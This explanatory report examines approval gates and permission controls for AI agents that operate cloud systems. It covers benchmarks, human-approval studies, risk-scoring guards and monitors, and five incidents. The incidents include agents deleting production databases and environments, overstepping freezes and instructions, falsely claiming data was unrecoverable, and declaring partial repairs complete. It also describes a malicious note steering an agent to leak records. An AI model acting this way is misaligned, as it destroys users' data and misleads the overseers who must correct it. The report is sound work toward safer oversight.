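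The custom agents that AWS customers build for their own tasks can also send progress notifications. AWS says this needs no extra setup and that the agent's instructions determine what it sends. Since 22 November, operators have been able to filter or turn off the notifications each connected service receives, which is a more dependable limit than an instruction.

Another AWS product, AWS FinOps Agent, helps customers manage their cloud spending. It posts to Slack without approval. For tickets in Jira, a work-tracking system, AWS says that operators pre-authorise the agent when they set up an automation, and it doesn't ask again while the automation runs. That is a sensible time to decide, because the person setting up the automation can see which tickets it will create and has time to think about them.

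Before deployment, code changes are the easiest writes to undo because a repository keeps every earlier version. After deployment, they can affect many systems. A change to a shared template may alter every server built from it, long after the incident that prompted the change.

They can also enlarge the agent's own powers. Since August, AWS customers have been able to import a custom agent's instructions from a file in a GitHub repository. An agent with write access to that repository could propose changes to its own instructions, which would take effect the next time somebody synced them. A company may also define the action role in a template kept with the rest of its code. The agent can't change the role's permissions boundary directly, but the deployment pipeline might change it if a tired reviewer merges the agent's edit to the template. An operator should keep both files in a repository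 that the agent can only read.

### Why a command's name is a poor guide

The simplest way to classify actions is by command name. Commands that begin with "get" or "list" run freely, those that begin with "update" wait for approval, and those that begin with "delete" are refused. This works for most commands, but it can let a risky command run or hold up a harmless one.

Some harmless operations have names that suggest a change. For example, the agent needs StartQueryExecution to run an Athena query. Such a query is normally meant to read data, but ReadOnlyAccess doesn't include the operation, so AWS had to add it to the optional reads separately.

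It would be more dangerous for the agent to make the opposite mistake and allow a change that deletes data. The PutRetentionPolicy operation sets how long CloudWatch keeps logs. If the agent cuts the period from a year to a day to save money, CloudWatch will delete nearly all of the old logs, though the operation's name doesn't mention deletion. Updating a CloudFormation stack can also delete a database if the new template leaves it out. AWS says the agent refuses to delete resources, but it is unclear whether the agent would recognise either change as a deletion.

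The same change may also be possible under several names, as when a Python script does what a typed Azure command would.

A tool can also change while its name stays the same. Microsoft's engineers found that an MCP server could expand what its tools did after a customer had connected it, and the protocol had no way to detect this. An operator's rule that allowed a read-only tool might therefore still allow it after it gained the ability to make changes. The engineers say they have fixed this problem in their own product.

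### The same restart on different servers

The same operation can be routine in one situation and disastrous in another, so even a perfect list of what each command does would not be enough to decide which ones an agent may run freely. In an example from AWS's operations blog, an application keeps restarting because it has reached its memory limit, and an agent fixes this by doubling the limit. That repair is fine on a quiet afternoon, but the post warns against assuming the same during a release, when engineers may be changing the application themselves.

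Microsoft's engineers make the general argument. They say that no policy can sort restarts, scaling and shutdowns into safe and unsafe from the command alone, because the answer depends on three inputs:

- **The operation.** Restarting a virtual machine interrupts it briefly. Deallocating it shuts it down and gives up the hardware it was using, so it stays off until somebody starts it again.
- **The target.** The machine may be disposable, or a critical production service may depend on it.
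- **The evidence.** A machine that has been shown to be unresponsive is a good candidate for a restart. If a check is missing, or the model has made up its result, the agent has no sound basis for acting.

Suppose the agent is about to restart a web server. If it is a test server and two monitoring systems agree that it stopped responding five minutes ago, there is little reason to wake someone for approval. If the server handles payments, the same evidence might justify a restart, but a person should probably choose when. If the monitoring system itself has failed, the agent has no reliable evidence of whether the server is broken, and even the test server might be in use.

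Action classes usually cover the operation and can sometimes cover the target. Evidence is harder to cover because it changes during the incident. Microsoft's agent once shut down a virtual machine after its safety checks had become unavailable. A rule based only on the command and the machine could have allowed that shutdown.

The argument is persuasive, but it makes classification much harder because somebody has to record which machines are critical and keep that record current. A machine labelled "test" may have been supporting a customer demonstration since last week. An agent that relies on the label could confidently misjudge how critical the machine is, even when its other evidence is good.

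### A risk score or a fixed rule?

The guard that Microsoft's engineers are building would apply this test automatically. It is separate from the agent's reasoning, so the reasoning that led to a bad shutdown isn't also used to check whether the shutdown is safe. The engineers compare the guard to the auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and to Meta's agent guardrails, which also classify actions before letting them run unattended.

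The guard is unfinished, and the engineers don't say how it weighs the three inputs, how often it allows harmful actions or blocks safe ones, or whether a language model produces the score. If one does, a malicious log entry that misleads the agent might also mislead the guard.

The guard's independence also depends on where it gets its evidence. If it reads only the agent's summary of a health check, it can't tell whether the agent invented the result. It would need to query the monitoring system directly, or at least see the original response. The engineers don't say whether the guard does either.

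A fixed rule is much easier to predict. GitLab's *Agent tool governance* describes a beta feature in which the code-hosting platform sorts tools into read, write and delete. Administrators can let each tool run without approval, require the user's approval or hide the tool from the agent. A project can tighten the rules of the group it belongs to but can't loosen them, whereas Azure lets a rule for a single conversation remove an approval requirement. If GitLab's rule service keeps failing, the agent gets no tools.

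An administrator can read these settings and know in advance what an agent will do. They can also test them once and expect the same result next time, which isn't true of a score that changes with the evidence. But the rules are predictable only if they are documented accurately. GitLab's table of defaults lists writes and deletions as requiring approval, while the same page later states that a tool with no configured rule always runs. An administrator who relied on the table might leave the settings unchanged and find that an agent had deleted something without asking.

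GitLab's categories also don't account for the target or the evidence. Depending on its setting, a write tool either asks for approval before every change or runs every change without asking, whether the change is trivial or dangerous.

Microsoft's engineers prefer "deterministic enforcement over model judgment", meaning controls that always produce the same decision for the same request. A risk score fits this principle only within fixed limits, such as their block on deletions. They intend the score for disputed cases, such as restarting an instance or draining a server of its work. With deletions blocked, a wrong score could still cause an outage but not a deletion.

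## How reliable are the agents and the people who approve their actions?

An approval gate is worth the delay only if the agent sometimes proposes a bad change and the approver notices. Researchers measured both in 2026, mostly in separate studies. The benchmarks described here tested research agents and coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. None included the agents that AWS, Microsoft and Google sell, so the scores show what this kind of system can do but not how well those products work.

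### Diagnosis and repair of one fault at a time

The best-known early benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench, date from 2025. In both, researchers put a fault into a running system and asked an agent to deal with it, but the tests for a successful repair were lenient. AIOpsLab passes a repair if every service is up afterwards, and ITBench passes it if the alert clears. Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) point out in *SREGym* that a simple loop of restarts could pass 8 of 18 ITBench repair problems without fixing anything.

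SREGym, their replacement, has 90 problems. Each runs an application on Kubernetes with simulated customer traffic and a hidden fault, such as a wrong network port or a failing disk. The agent submits a written diagnosis, then repairs the system. A language model grades the diagnosis against nine yes-or-no questions, and it agreed with a human expert on 95 of 100 sampled answers. Ordinary software checks the repair by testing whether the fault is gone and the system is healthy.

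The researchers ran each agent three times on every problem. Without distractions, the results were:

| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Successful repair | Both in the same run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 75.6% | 60.7% |
| Stratus (a research agent), Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 78.5% | 54.8% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 63.7% | 53.3% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 40.4% | 27.4% |

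When the researchers added brief, unrelated disturbances, every agent's diagnoses got worse, and Claude Code's diagnosis score fell to 62.6%. The agents tended to blame the first plausible anomaly they found, and some then disregarded evidence of the real cause because it didn't fit.

Diagnosis and repair are less closely linked than an approver might assume. The agents failed to repair the fault in 11% to 32% of runs after a correct diagnosis, and succeeded in 22% to 62% of runs after a wrong one. When they succeeded despite a wrong diagnosis, it was sometimes because they applied a common remedy for a symptom without understanding the cause, and sometimes because they saw that the fault was still there and tried something else. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, Stratus made an average of 3.8 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a correct one.

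Nobody had to approve those attempts. If an engineer had to approve each write separately, an agent that learns by trying would interrupt them repeatedly, mostly for changes that don't work. Requiring approval could therefore lower the agent's repair rate even if the engineer never made a mistake.

The scores also depend heavily on the type of fault. Claude Code's end-to-end success rate was 60.8% on problems from AIOpsLab and ITBench, but only 28.2% on 13 new problems that included hardware faults and several faults at once. On a disk fault, Stratus and Claude Code attributed the problem to the application in every run, and neither proposed checking the disk.

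By the autumn these results were already history, because OpenAI and Anthropic had both released much stronger models.

### Correct repairs that still fail

*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested some of those newer models on 20 repair tasks in October. The tasks use three applications: a copy of the chat service Slack, an online shop and a business management system. The agent has an hour and limited permissions. To pass, it must restore normal service while traffic continues, without damaging protected data or changing anything outside the task. The repair must also survive a restart or a recurrence of whatever triggered the fault.

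The best configuration passed 64.3% of its trials. GPT-6 Astra passed 59% and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54%, averaged over all the settings for how long a model reasons before it acts. The weakest of the ten models passed 26%. In the eight models with five settings, longer reasoning raised the pass rate only a little, from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest, while the average cost more than doubled.

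In 1,638 trials the agent made every change in the reference solution, yet it passed only 59% of them. About half of the rest failed because the agent stopped too soon, for instance while a queue of delayed work was still draining or before cleaning up duplicate records left by the fault. This breakdown is approximate because the paper's failure counts and pass rates don't quite agree.

Most of the others failed a safety check, often because the agent had made a further, harmful change. In 38 trials, the agent corrected the number of database connections and then raised it above the permitted maximum. Agents that made no further changes after a full repair passed 70% of the time, compared with 53% for those that did.

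In 448 failed trials the agent changed a setting that the task didn't permit, usually in a part of the system unrelated to the fault. The agent had the technical permission to make these changes, so an approval gate is meant to catch this kind of error. An engineer who knows the fault is in the job queue may well question a change to the database server.

An incomplete repair would be harder for an approver to catch. Twelve of the tasks contained more than one fault, and in 595 trials on those tasks the agent made only some of the necessary changes. It declared 549 of these repairs complete. Each request in such a trial could look reasonable, leaving the engineer nothing to reject, so checking the repair afterwards matters as much as approving it beforehand.

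Fu and colleagues also cite similar results. On R2Act, a test of how agents choose repairs, agents still chose an invalid action for 39.5% to 62.0% of correctly diagnosed incidents. On DBA-Bench, human database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the faults, while the best automated system repaired 17.9%. Skilled people evidently still do this work much better than agents, but that doesn't mean they are good at reviewing an agent's work.

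### Many faults at once

In most benchmarks, the agent receives one incident and submits an answer. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) instead injected about sixty faults over an hour, with around six active at any time. The agent received no incident description, only a growing list of alerts. The software woke it every two minutes and gave it 110 seconds to work.

The researchers scored each fault in three stages: connecting the right alerts, finding the responsible component and repairing it before the benchmark removed the fault. The best system scored 41.3 out of 100 and located 49.1% of the faults. A scripted runbook with no language model had the highest repair rate, at 2.4%.

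The repair rate of one fault in forty may understate what agents can do in ordinary use, because Tian and colleagues designed the schedule to be punishing. Each fault lasted only 4 to 12 minutes, and even successful repairs typically took 7 to 13 minutes. The systems also ran on Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna with a budget of under $8 a run, so the strongest models of 2026 might do considerably better.

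The study is more useful as a warning about speed. In one run, Claude Code found the right service but tried two useless configuration changes and a patch that the benchmark's safety rules rejected. It reached the correct repair two minutes before the fault ended, which was too late to count. With a five-minute wait for approval, nearly every successful repair in the study would have come too late.

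However, acting quickly can be worse than doing nothing. Tian and colleagues compared each system with a run in which nobody intervened. With GPT-5.6 Luna, most agents slightly reduced the harm to customers. With Kimi K2.5, several increased it, and in the worst case customers experienced about 50% more disruption than without an agent.

| Benchmark, 2026 | What the agent faces | Best diagnosis | Best repair |
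|---|---|---|---|
| SREGym, May | 90 problems, one at a time | 72.6% | 78.5% |
| SRE-Marathon, September | About 60 overlapping faults per run | 49.1% | 2.4% |
| Incident-Arena, October | 20 tasks with strict safety checks | Not graded | 64.3% |

This table can't be used to rank the models, because the tasks, time limits and definitions of success all differ. SREGym and Incident-Arena always contain a fault, so neither tests whether an agent will leave a healthy system alone. That matters for approval when an operator often gets false alarms.

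### AWS's figures from its customers

AWS has published much higher figures. In March 2026 it wrote that customers and partners in the preview had reported 94% accuracy in finding root causes, investigations up to 80% faster, and up to 75% lower MTTR (mean time to recovery, the average time from a failure to the return of normal service).

These are reports from users, not results from a controlled test. "Up to" describes the best case, so a typical customer may have gained much less. The accuracy figure is plausible for routine incidents, given how much SREGym's scores varied with the type of fault. But a real incident has no known correct answer to check the agent against. The team decides the cause, perhaps after reading the agent's explanation, and a team that accepts a wrong explanation will count it as correct.

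According to one customer's account on AWS's site, the customer's average recovery time for infrastructure incidents fell from 9.07 hours to 3.25 hours, a reduction of 64%. The customer had also connected the agent to its logs, tickets and code repositories, which its engineers had previously searched one by one. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from bringing the data together.

Engineers still carried out the repairs during the preview, so AWS's figures support the claim that an agent can save a team time on diagnosis, but they don't measure how often an agent's own write actions succeed. InfoQ repeated AWS's figures when the agent became generally available, and reported that developers on Reddit were asking who would be accountable for its mistakes.

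### How often people catch a dangerous command

The largest test of approvers comes from coding agents. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who face many requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. The company published data on the problem in August 2026 in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission prompts. To find out whether users read the prompts, Anthropic had a research firm hire 1,053 testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. At one point in each session, the software replaced the text of a normal prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command did not run, even if the tester approved it.

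Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the command. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Part of that fall may be because people who click quickly see more prompts and so are more likely to reach 50.

Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a separate model checks each action and blocks those that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89%. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

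Auto mode missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only 6 of those. Adding a routine approval click after the automatic check would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

There are good reasons to be careful with this result. Anthropic had an interest in the comparison, which it published to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers weren't working on their own code, and an engineer whose company's payment system is at risk will probably read more carefully. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in the experiment, which matters because a check that blocked everything would also catch every dangerous command.

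Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleted rows in a production database, occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. A model also graded the sessions.

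Many users had stopped reviewing each command. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Some users had written rules that let any Python program run, which removes nearly every limit.

Even so, Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Reviewing three important changes a week is a different job from approving a hundred commands in a morning. Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, but only 3% of single commands. People may read plans more closely because plans are less frequent and easier to understand, though they may also reject a sound plan because they want something different.

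According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity told a US government consultation that approval fatigue was a core vulnerability. Microsoft argued that agents should refer only higher-impact or uncertain actions to people. Researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to exploit this weakness by wearing reviewers down with requests or giving them harmless-looking summaries.

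### Would fewer requests make people more careful?

If people approve badly because they see too many requests, an automatic filter that passes on only the suspicious ones should help. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks, and seven, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages, went beyond them.

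One group approved or denied every action and blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones. A second group saw only the ten actions that a model had picked for review. Those ten included all seven unrequested actions, but the group blocked only 53.9% of them.

A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. This group blocked the least, stopping 97 of 245 unrequested actions (39.6%). Only 15 actions got through under an "allow" rule. People had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they approved 133 of the 199 requests that followed. Yan describes this as a gap between stating a preference and committing to a rule.

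It isn't clear why people who had asked to be consulted then approved so many of the requests. Writing the rules may have made them feel they had already dealt with the risk. The comparison is also slightly unfair, because people who chose "never" didn't see those requests, so the participants who answered them were the more permissive ones.

Some of the approval decisions were reasonable, too. Nearly everyone let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, although the task didn't require it. In the group that reviewed everything, only 12 of 34 people let it permanently delete an old timesheet.

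The participants weren't cloud engineers, and the test used a travel assistant rather than a production database. The result still raises a concern about designs such as the guard Microsoft's engineers are building, which refers risky actions to a person. Even if the filter correctly identifies the actions that need a decision, the person may approve them anyway. The request probably needs to explain why the filter flagged the action.

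### What a 97% approval rate can mean

A high approval rate can result from good proposals or from inattentive reviewers. The rate combines the two:

**approval rate = (share of good proposals × how often people approve them) + (share of bad proposals × how often people approve those)**

Suppose two teams each receive 1,000 requests and approve 970. On the first team, the agent makes 30 bad proposals and the engineers reject exactly those. On the second, the agent makes 200 bad proposals and the engineers reject 30 requests roughly at random. A dashboard would show a 97% approval rate for both teams, even though the second would let through about 194 bad changes.

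The approval rate is least informative when bad proposals are rare. If one request in a hundred is dangerous and people approve all the others, a team that catches every dangerous request approves 99% of requests, and a team that catches none approves 100%. An operator could not tell that difference from ordinary month-to-month variation.

People who repeatedly approve an agent's actions haven't necessarily decided that it should stop asking. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver. This matters because Microsoft wants operators to have confidence in an agent before they choose Autonomous mode, and a long run of approvals is the obvious basis for that confidence.

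Three kinds of measurement can help separate good proposals from inattentive approval.

**Seeded faulty proposals** measure reviewers' attention directly. The operator shows reviewers a request known to be bad and records whether they reject it, as Anthropic did. A cloud team could do this as a drill, with a mock request to restart the wrong server. The request must be unable to run even if someone approves it. The drill should also include good requests, since a reviewer who rejects everything would otherwise get a perfect score. It needs more than a handful of trials, because if reviewers catch 10 of 20 bad requests, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 73%.

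In an outcome check, the operator follows each approved change to see whether the service recovered, whether the repair lasted and whether anyone had to undo it. Incident-Arena's restart test is a good model, because a repair can look successful for several minutes before it fails. These checks measure the quality of the agent's proposals better than the reviewer's attention, and they miss some errors. For example, a firewall rule that is too wide breaks nothing, and SREGym's agents often repaired a fault after misdiagnosing it. A team should also check a sample of rejected requests to learn how many good repairs its engineers turned away.

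The time an engineer spends on each decision is easy to record and works best as a warning that something needs a closer look. An engineer who approves a long command within two seconds hasn't read it. A slow approval proves much less, because the engineer may have been doing something else.

The operator also needs to record what the agent does after a rejection. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for another route when a person refuses permission. If a reviewer rejects a change and then approves nearly the same one, the rejection offers little protection, but it would still count as evidence of careful review.

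### What an approval request should show

Even an attentive engineer can approve a bad change if the request leaves out relevant facts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with AI agents and users' files. Weak review by the user contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of the 290, the user had let actions run without prompts, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect. Approving "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine but authorises whatever the script contains.

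Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much the contents of a request matter when an action looks harmless alone but completes something the user has forbidden. In their example, a user lets an agent send an auditor only summary totals. A malicious note leads the agent to copy the full invoice records into a file, and the agent then asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both approved, and the request doesn't show what the file contains.

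Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them malicious. Every volunteer used one of four designs, each of which built on the one before:

| The request shows | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action and its details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's original limits and a full log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
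| The same facts, with one sentence on the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. The sentence on the combined effect may have helped further, but the evidence is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the sentence reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, with a plausible range from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase.

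With better requests, people also took about twice as long to decide and approved slightly fewer of the safe requests. An extra 17 seconds matters little for one decision during an outage, but forty such decisions would add about 11 minutes. Half of the requests in the study were malicious, so the volunteers had far more reason to stay alert than an engineer whose agent is usually right, and the improvement might be smaller in ordinary work.

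Even with the best design, volunteers approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. When the harm depended on several earlier steps, they approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with or without the design's extra sentence.

These results suggest that a request to approve a cloud repair should at least show the exact operation, the resource it will change, any limits the operator has set and the relevant earlier steps. AWS's approval record identifies the exact paused call, which is necessary but not enough. The request could also describe the effect in a simple sentence, such as "This opens the customer database to every address on the internet." In a case Anthropic reports, somebody asked Claude for read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. Auto mode blocked the action, but an engineer who saw only the role's name, without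 a sentence explaining its effect, might have approved it.

*Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that requests should also show whether the user can recover from the action. This makes sense for cloud changes, since an engineer can reasonably decide faster when undoing a mistake takes one command. It would also make sense to show how old the agent's evidence is and whether a second source confirms it. Hossain and colleagues didn't test either idea, so an operator who adds them should use seeded requests to check whether they improve decisions.

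Any summary of the effect also risks automation bias, which means accepting a machine's advice without checking it enough. If the summary is wrong, an engineer who trusts it may do worse than one who reads the log. Hossain and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a display helped people find an agent's errors faster but also made them more confident when they were wrong.

They therefore built their summaries from a separate record of the agent's actions, not from the agent's own account, and linked each claim to the events behind it. In tests without human reviewers, the monitoring software that keeps this record identified 89.2% of harmful actions. When part of the record was missing, it identified only 63.8% of the harmful actions that depended on earlier steps. Cloud incidents often interrupt logging and monitoring, so summaries may be least reliable during outages, when engineers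 have the least time to check them.

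## What has gone wrong when agents acted without a working check?

In each of the five incidents described here, an AI agent shut down or deleted something it should have left alone. Only Azure SRE Agent is a cloud operations agent. Kiro, Replit's agent, Claude Code and Cursor are coding tools, but in these cases they could also change live systems. Their failures are relevant because a cloud provider carries out a valid deletion request whichever kind of agent sends it, and because AWS's published design for acting on mitigation plans hands the plans to Kiro.

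### Azure SRE Agent: a shutdown after three of five checks

Azure SRE Agent had instructions to deallocate (shut down) virtual machines after completing five safety checks. Once, a logging service failed when the agent had completed only three. Microsoft's engineers write that the agent should have stopped and referred the decision to a person. Instead, it matched the situation to a case in its notes from earlier work. Deallocating had been safe in that case, so the agent shut the machine down.

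The remembered case was poor evidence about the current one because a machine that was idle last month may be running a customer's job today. The missing checks might have revealed such a change. Microsoft had an approval policy, but it didn't cover the route the agent used.

The engineers don't say when the incident happened, what the machine was for or whether the shutdown harmed anyone, so the damage may have been slight. They are building a risk-scoring guard to catch this kind of failure. When they review a design, they also ask whether an operation reliably stops being automatic if its evidence is missing, stale or ambiguous.

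An approval click would have helped only if the request had appeared and had shown that checks were missing. An engineer who saw only "Deallocate this machine?" from an agent whose job was to deallocate machines would probably have agreed. A short program that counted the results and stopped unless all five were present would have been more reliable, and it wouldn't have required anyone to be awake.

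In another case from the same account, a person was involved but didn't stop the agent. During an early test, the agent's access to GitHub expired. The agent started a new login, asked a researcher to complete it, and stored the resulting credentials for reuse. The researcher presumably thought this was a routine sign-in. Microsoft now keeps real credentials outside the isolated machine where the agent's code runs and adds one to a request only as the request leaves. Each credential can be used only once.

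### Kiro: a deleted environment and two explanations

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro had caused an interruption at AWS the previous December. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the newspaper's account came from four people familiar with the matter. They said engineers had allowed Kiro to make certain changes, and that the tool chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours.

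Deleting and rebuilding an environment is a common way to fix a test system, because nobody depends on it. In a live system, customers lose the service until the rebuild is finished.

The Financial Times also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them and gave the tools the same permissions. The engineers didn't need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally have required. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable".

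Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions, and that it received no customer inquiries about the interruption. A spokesperson told Palyekar, Sultan and Ghosh of Reuters that the region was one of two in mainland China and the disruption was brief. Amazon also said that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem.

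Amazon and the Financial Times also disagree about a second incident, which the newspaper linked to another coding tool, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". But it had also said that the incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service", so it may accept that something happened internally.

The two accounts of the December interruption are easier to reconcile. Amazon calls Kiro's involvement a coincidence but doesn't deny it, and in both accounts the permissions were too broad. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the environment, but the permissions only made the deletion possible. If the Financial Times is right, Kiro chose to do it. Either narrower permissions or a better decision would have prevented the interruption.

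It is harder to tell whether an approval click would have prevented the deletion. AWS says Kiro asks for authorisation before any action by default, so the engineer had either changed that setting or approved the deletion. The senior employee said engineers had let the agent work "without intervention", which suggests the setting had been changed. An engineer might have refused a request as conspicuous as deleting a live environment, particularly if the request showed that customers were using the system. A second reviewer would probably have had a better chance of noticing the problem, having not already trusted Kiro with the job. After the incident, AWS made peer review mandatory for production access and trained staff.

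### Replit: a freeze that existed only in words

Replit sells a platform on which an AI agent builds apps from requests in ordinary language. In July 2025, the agent deleted the live database of an app that Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building with it.

The agent could reach that database because, as SaaStr explains, the app used the same one for development and real data, which Lemkin's team hadn't realised. The team had declared a freeze on all changes, or "code and action freeze" (Fortune, 2025), and had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. According to SFist (2025), the agent also had an instruction to show all proposed changes before making them, but no software enforced this approval step.

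After some database queries returned no results, the agent ran commands that deleted records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies. It then falsely told Lemkin that he couldn't recover them, but SaaStr got the data back. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback feature that covered database changes. If Lemkin had accepted the agent's answer, he might have lost the data permanently.

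Replit responded within days by announcing separate databases for development and production. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reports that these were first available in beta. By July 2026 Replit was connecting the agent's sessions to the development database automatically. It also announced a planning mode in which the agent can discuss changes but not make them. SaaStr welcomed the mode but doubted that it would enforce a freeze.

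A real approval gate would probably have prevented the deletion, because Lemkin had asked for no changes at all and any request during the freeze would have been suspicious. Without a freeze, someone who believed the agent was working on a separate test database might well have approved the deletion.

Microsoft's engineers also saw an agent break an instruction that nothing enforced. The agent had to interpret a screenshot in an alert but had no tool for reading images, so it sent the screenshot to a free service on the public internet, although its prompt had told it not to. The screenshot was a test image, but the agent could have sent customers' data the same way. Microsoft now blocks outside connections by default, at a point the agent can't modify.

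### Claude Code: an old record of what existed

On 26 February 2026, Claude Code deleted the AWS systems behind DataTalks.Club, an online course platform. The engineer responsible, writing as alexeyondata, described the deletion in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*.

The engineer was using Terraform, a tool that builds cloud resources from a written description. Terraform keeps a state file, which is its record of what it has built. The deletion happened in four steps:

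1. The engineer had changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Terraform therefore had no record of the existing systems and began building duplicates.
2. The engineer noticed a surprisingly long list of new resources, stopped the run and told Claude Code to delete only the duplicates.
3. While that was going on, the engineer copied the old state file to the new computer. Claude Code unpacked it and replaced the current one, so Terraform's record now included the live course platform.
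4. Claude Code announced that it would finish the job with "terraform destroy", which removes everything in the state file. The engineer thought this sounded logical and didn't stop it.

The command deleted the database, the network and the servers, along with the automatic backups. The platform held two and a half years of coursework, with more than 1.9 million rows in one table. The engineer paid for a higher level of AWS support, which added about 10% to the monthly bill. AWS's staff found a backup that wasn't visible in the engineer's console and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

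Claude Code had also sensibly recommended keeping the new website's infrastructure separate from the course platform, but the engineer combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

An approval click would probably not have prevented this deletion. Claude Code had already explained what it was about to do, and the engineer had read the explanation and agreed.

A list of the resources to be destroyed might have worked better, since an unexpected list had alerted the engineer earlier that evening. Terraform normally prints such a list and waits for confirmation before destroying anything, but this command ran with automatic approval.

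The engineer has returned to recommendation-only mode, no longer letting agents run Terraform commands and reviewing every plan before carrying it out by hand. The engineer also turned on deletion protection and created backups that Terraform doesn't manage. Each night, a program now restores the latest backup to a new database and runs a simple query to check that it works.

### Cursor: a token that allowed too much

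PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, lost its live database on 24 April 2026. Its founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the AI agent Cursor was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. Cursor was running Claude Opus 4.6, with project rules against guessing.

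When Cursor ran into a credential problem, it tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. The volume held production data, and nobody had asked Cursor to delete anything. It used an access token from a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know that it also allowed deletions.

Railway kept the volume's backups in the volume itself, so they were lost too, and PocketOS's most recent other backup was three months old. The following morning, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct bookings from payments, calendars and e-mails. Railway later recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware.

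Railway's website already delayed the deletion of a volume for 48 hours so that a customer could undo it, but requests from programs took effect at once. After the incident, Railway extended the delay to those requests (Railway, 2026). Crane had instead asked for a confirmation step that an agent can't complete by itself and for tokens with narrower permissions. With a delay, nobody needs to recognise the mistake beforehand, but the service still fails when the volume disappears, and somebody has to notice within two days.

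An approval click might have prevented this deletion, depending on what the request showed. Since the task didn't call for deleting anything, an attentive engineer would have had reason to refuse. But a request that identified the volume only by a code could have looked like routine work in staging. Cursor later wrote that it had wrongly guessed the deletion would affect only staging. If the request had shown that the volume held PocketOS's live bookings, almost anyone would have rejected it.

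### Sorting the causes

Most of the incidents had more than one cause. The table separates an agent's bad decision from the evidence it used, the permissions it had and what the existing safeguards covered.

| Agent | Wrong judgement | Stale or missing evidence | Excess permission | Check that did not cover the route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure SRE Agent | Yes | Yes, two checks missing | No | Yes |
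| Kiro | Yes, according to the Financial Times; Amazon blames user error | Not reported | Yes, in both accounts | Not reported |
| Replit's agent | Yes | Possibly, since it acted after empty query results | Yes | No, the freeze had no enforcement |
| Claude Code | Yes | Yes, an old state file | Yes | No, automatic approval was on |
| Cursor | Yes | Yes, an unverified assumption | Yes | Yes |

Wrong judgement is the most common cause and the hardest to investigate. Replit's agent told Lemkin that it had "panicked", and Cursor listed the rules it had broken. A language model writes such explanations after the event, and they may not describe what led to the action. Replit's agent had also just given Lemkin false information about his backups. Microsoft's engineers expect better models to make fewer mistakes, but not to limit the damage when one happens.

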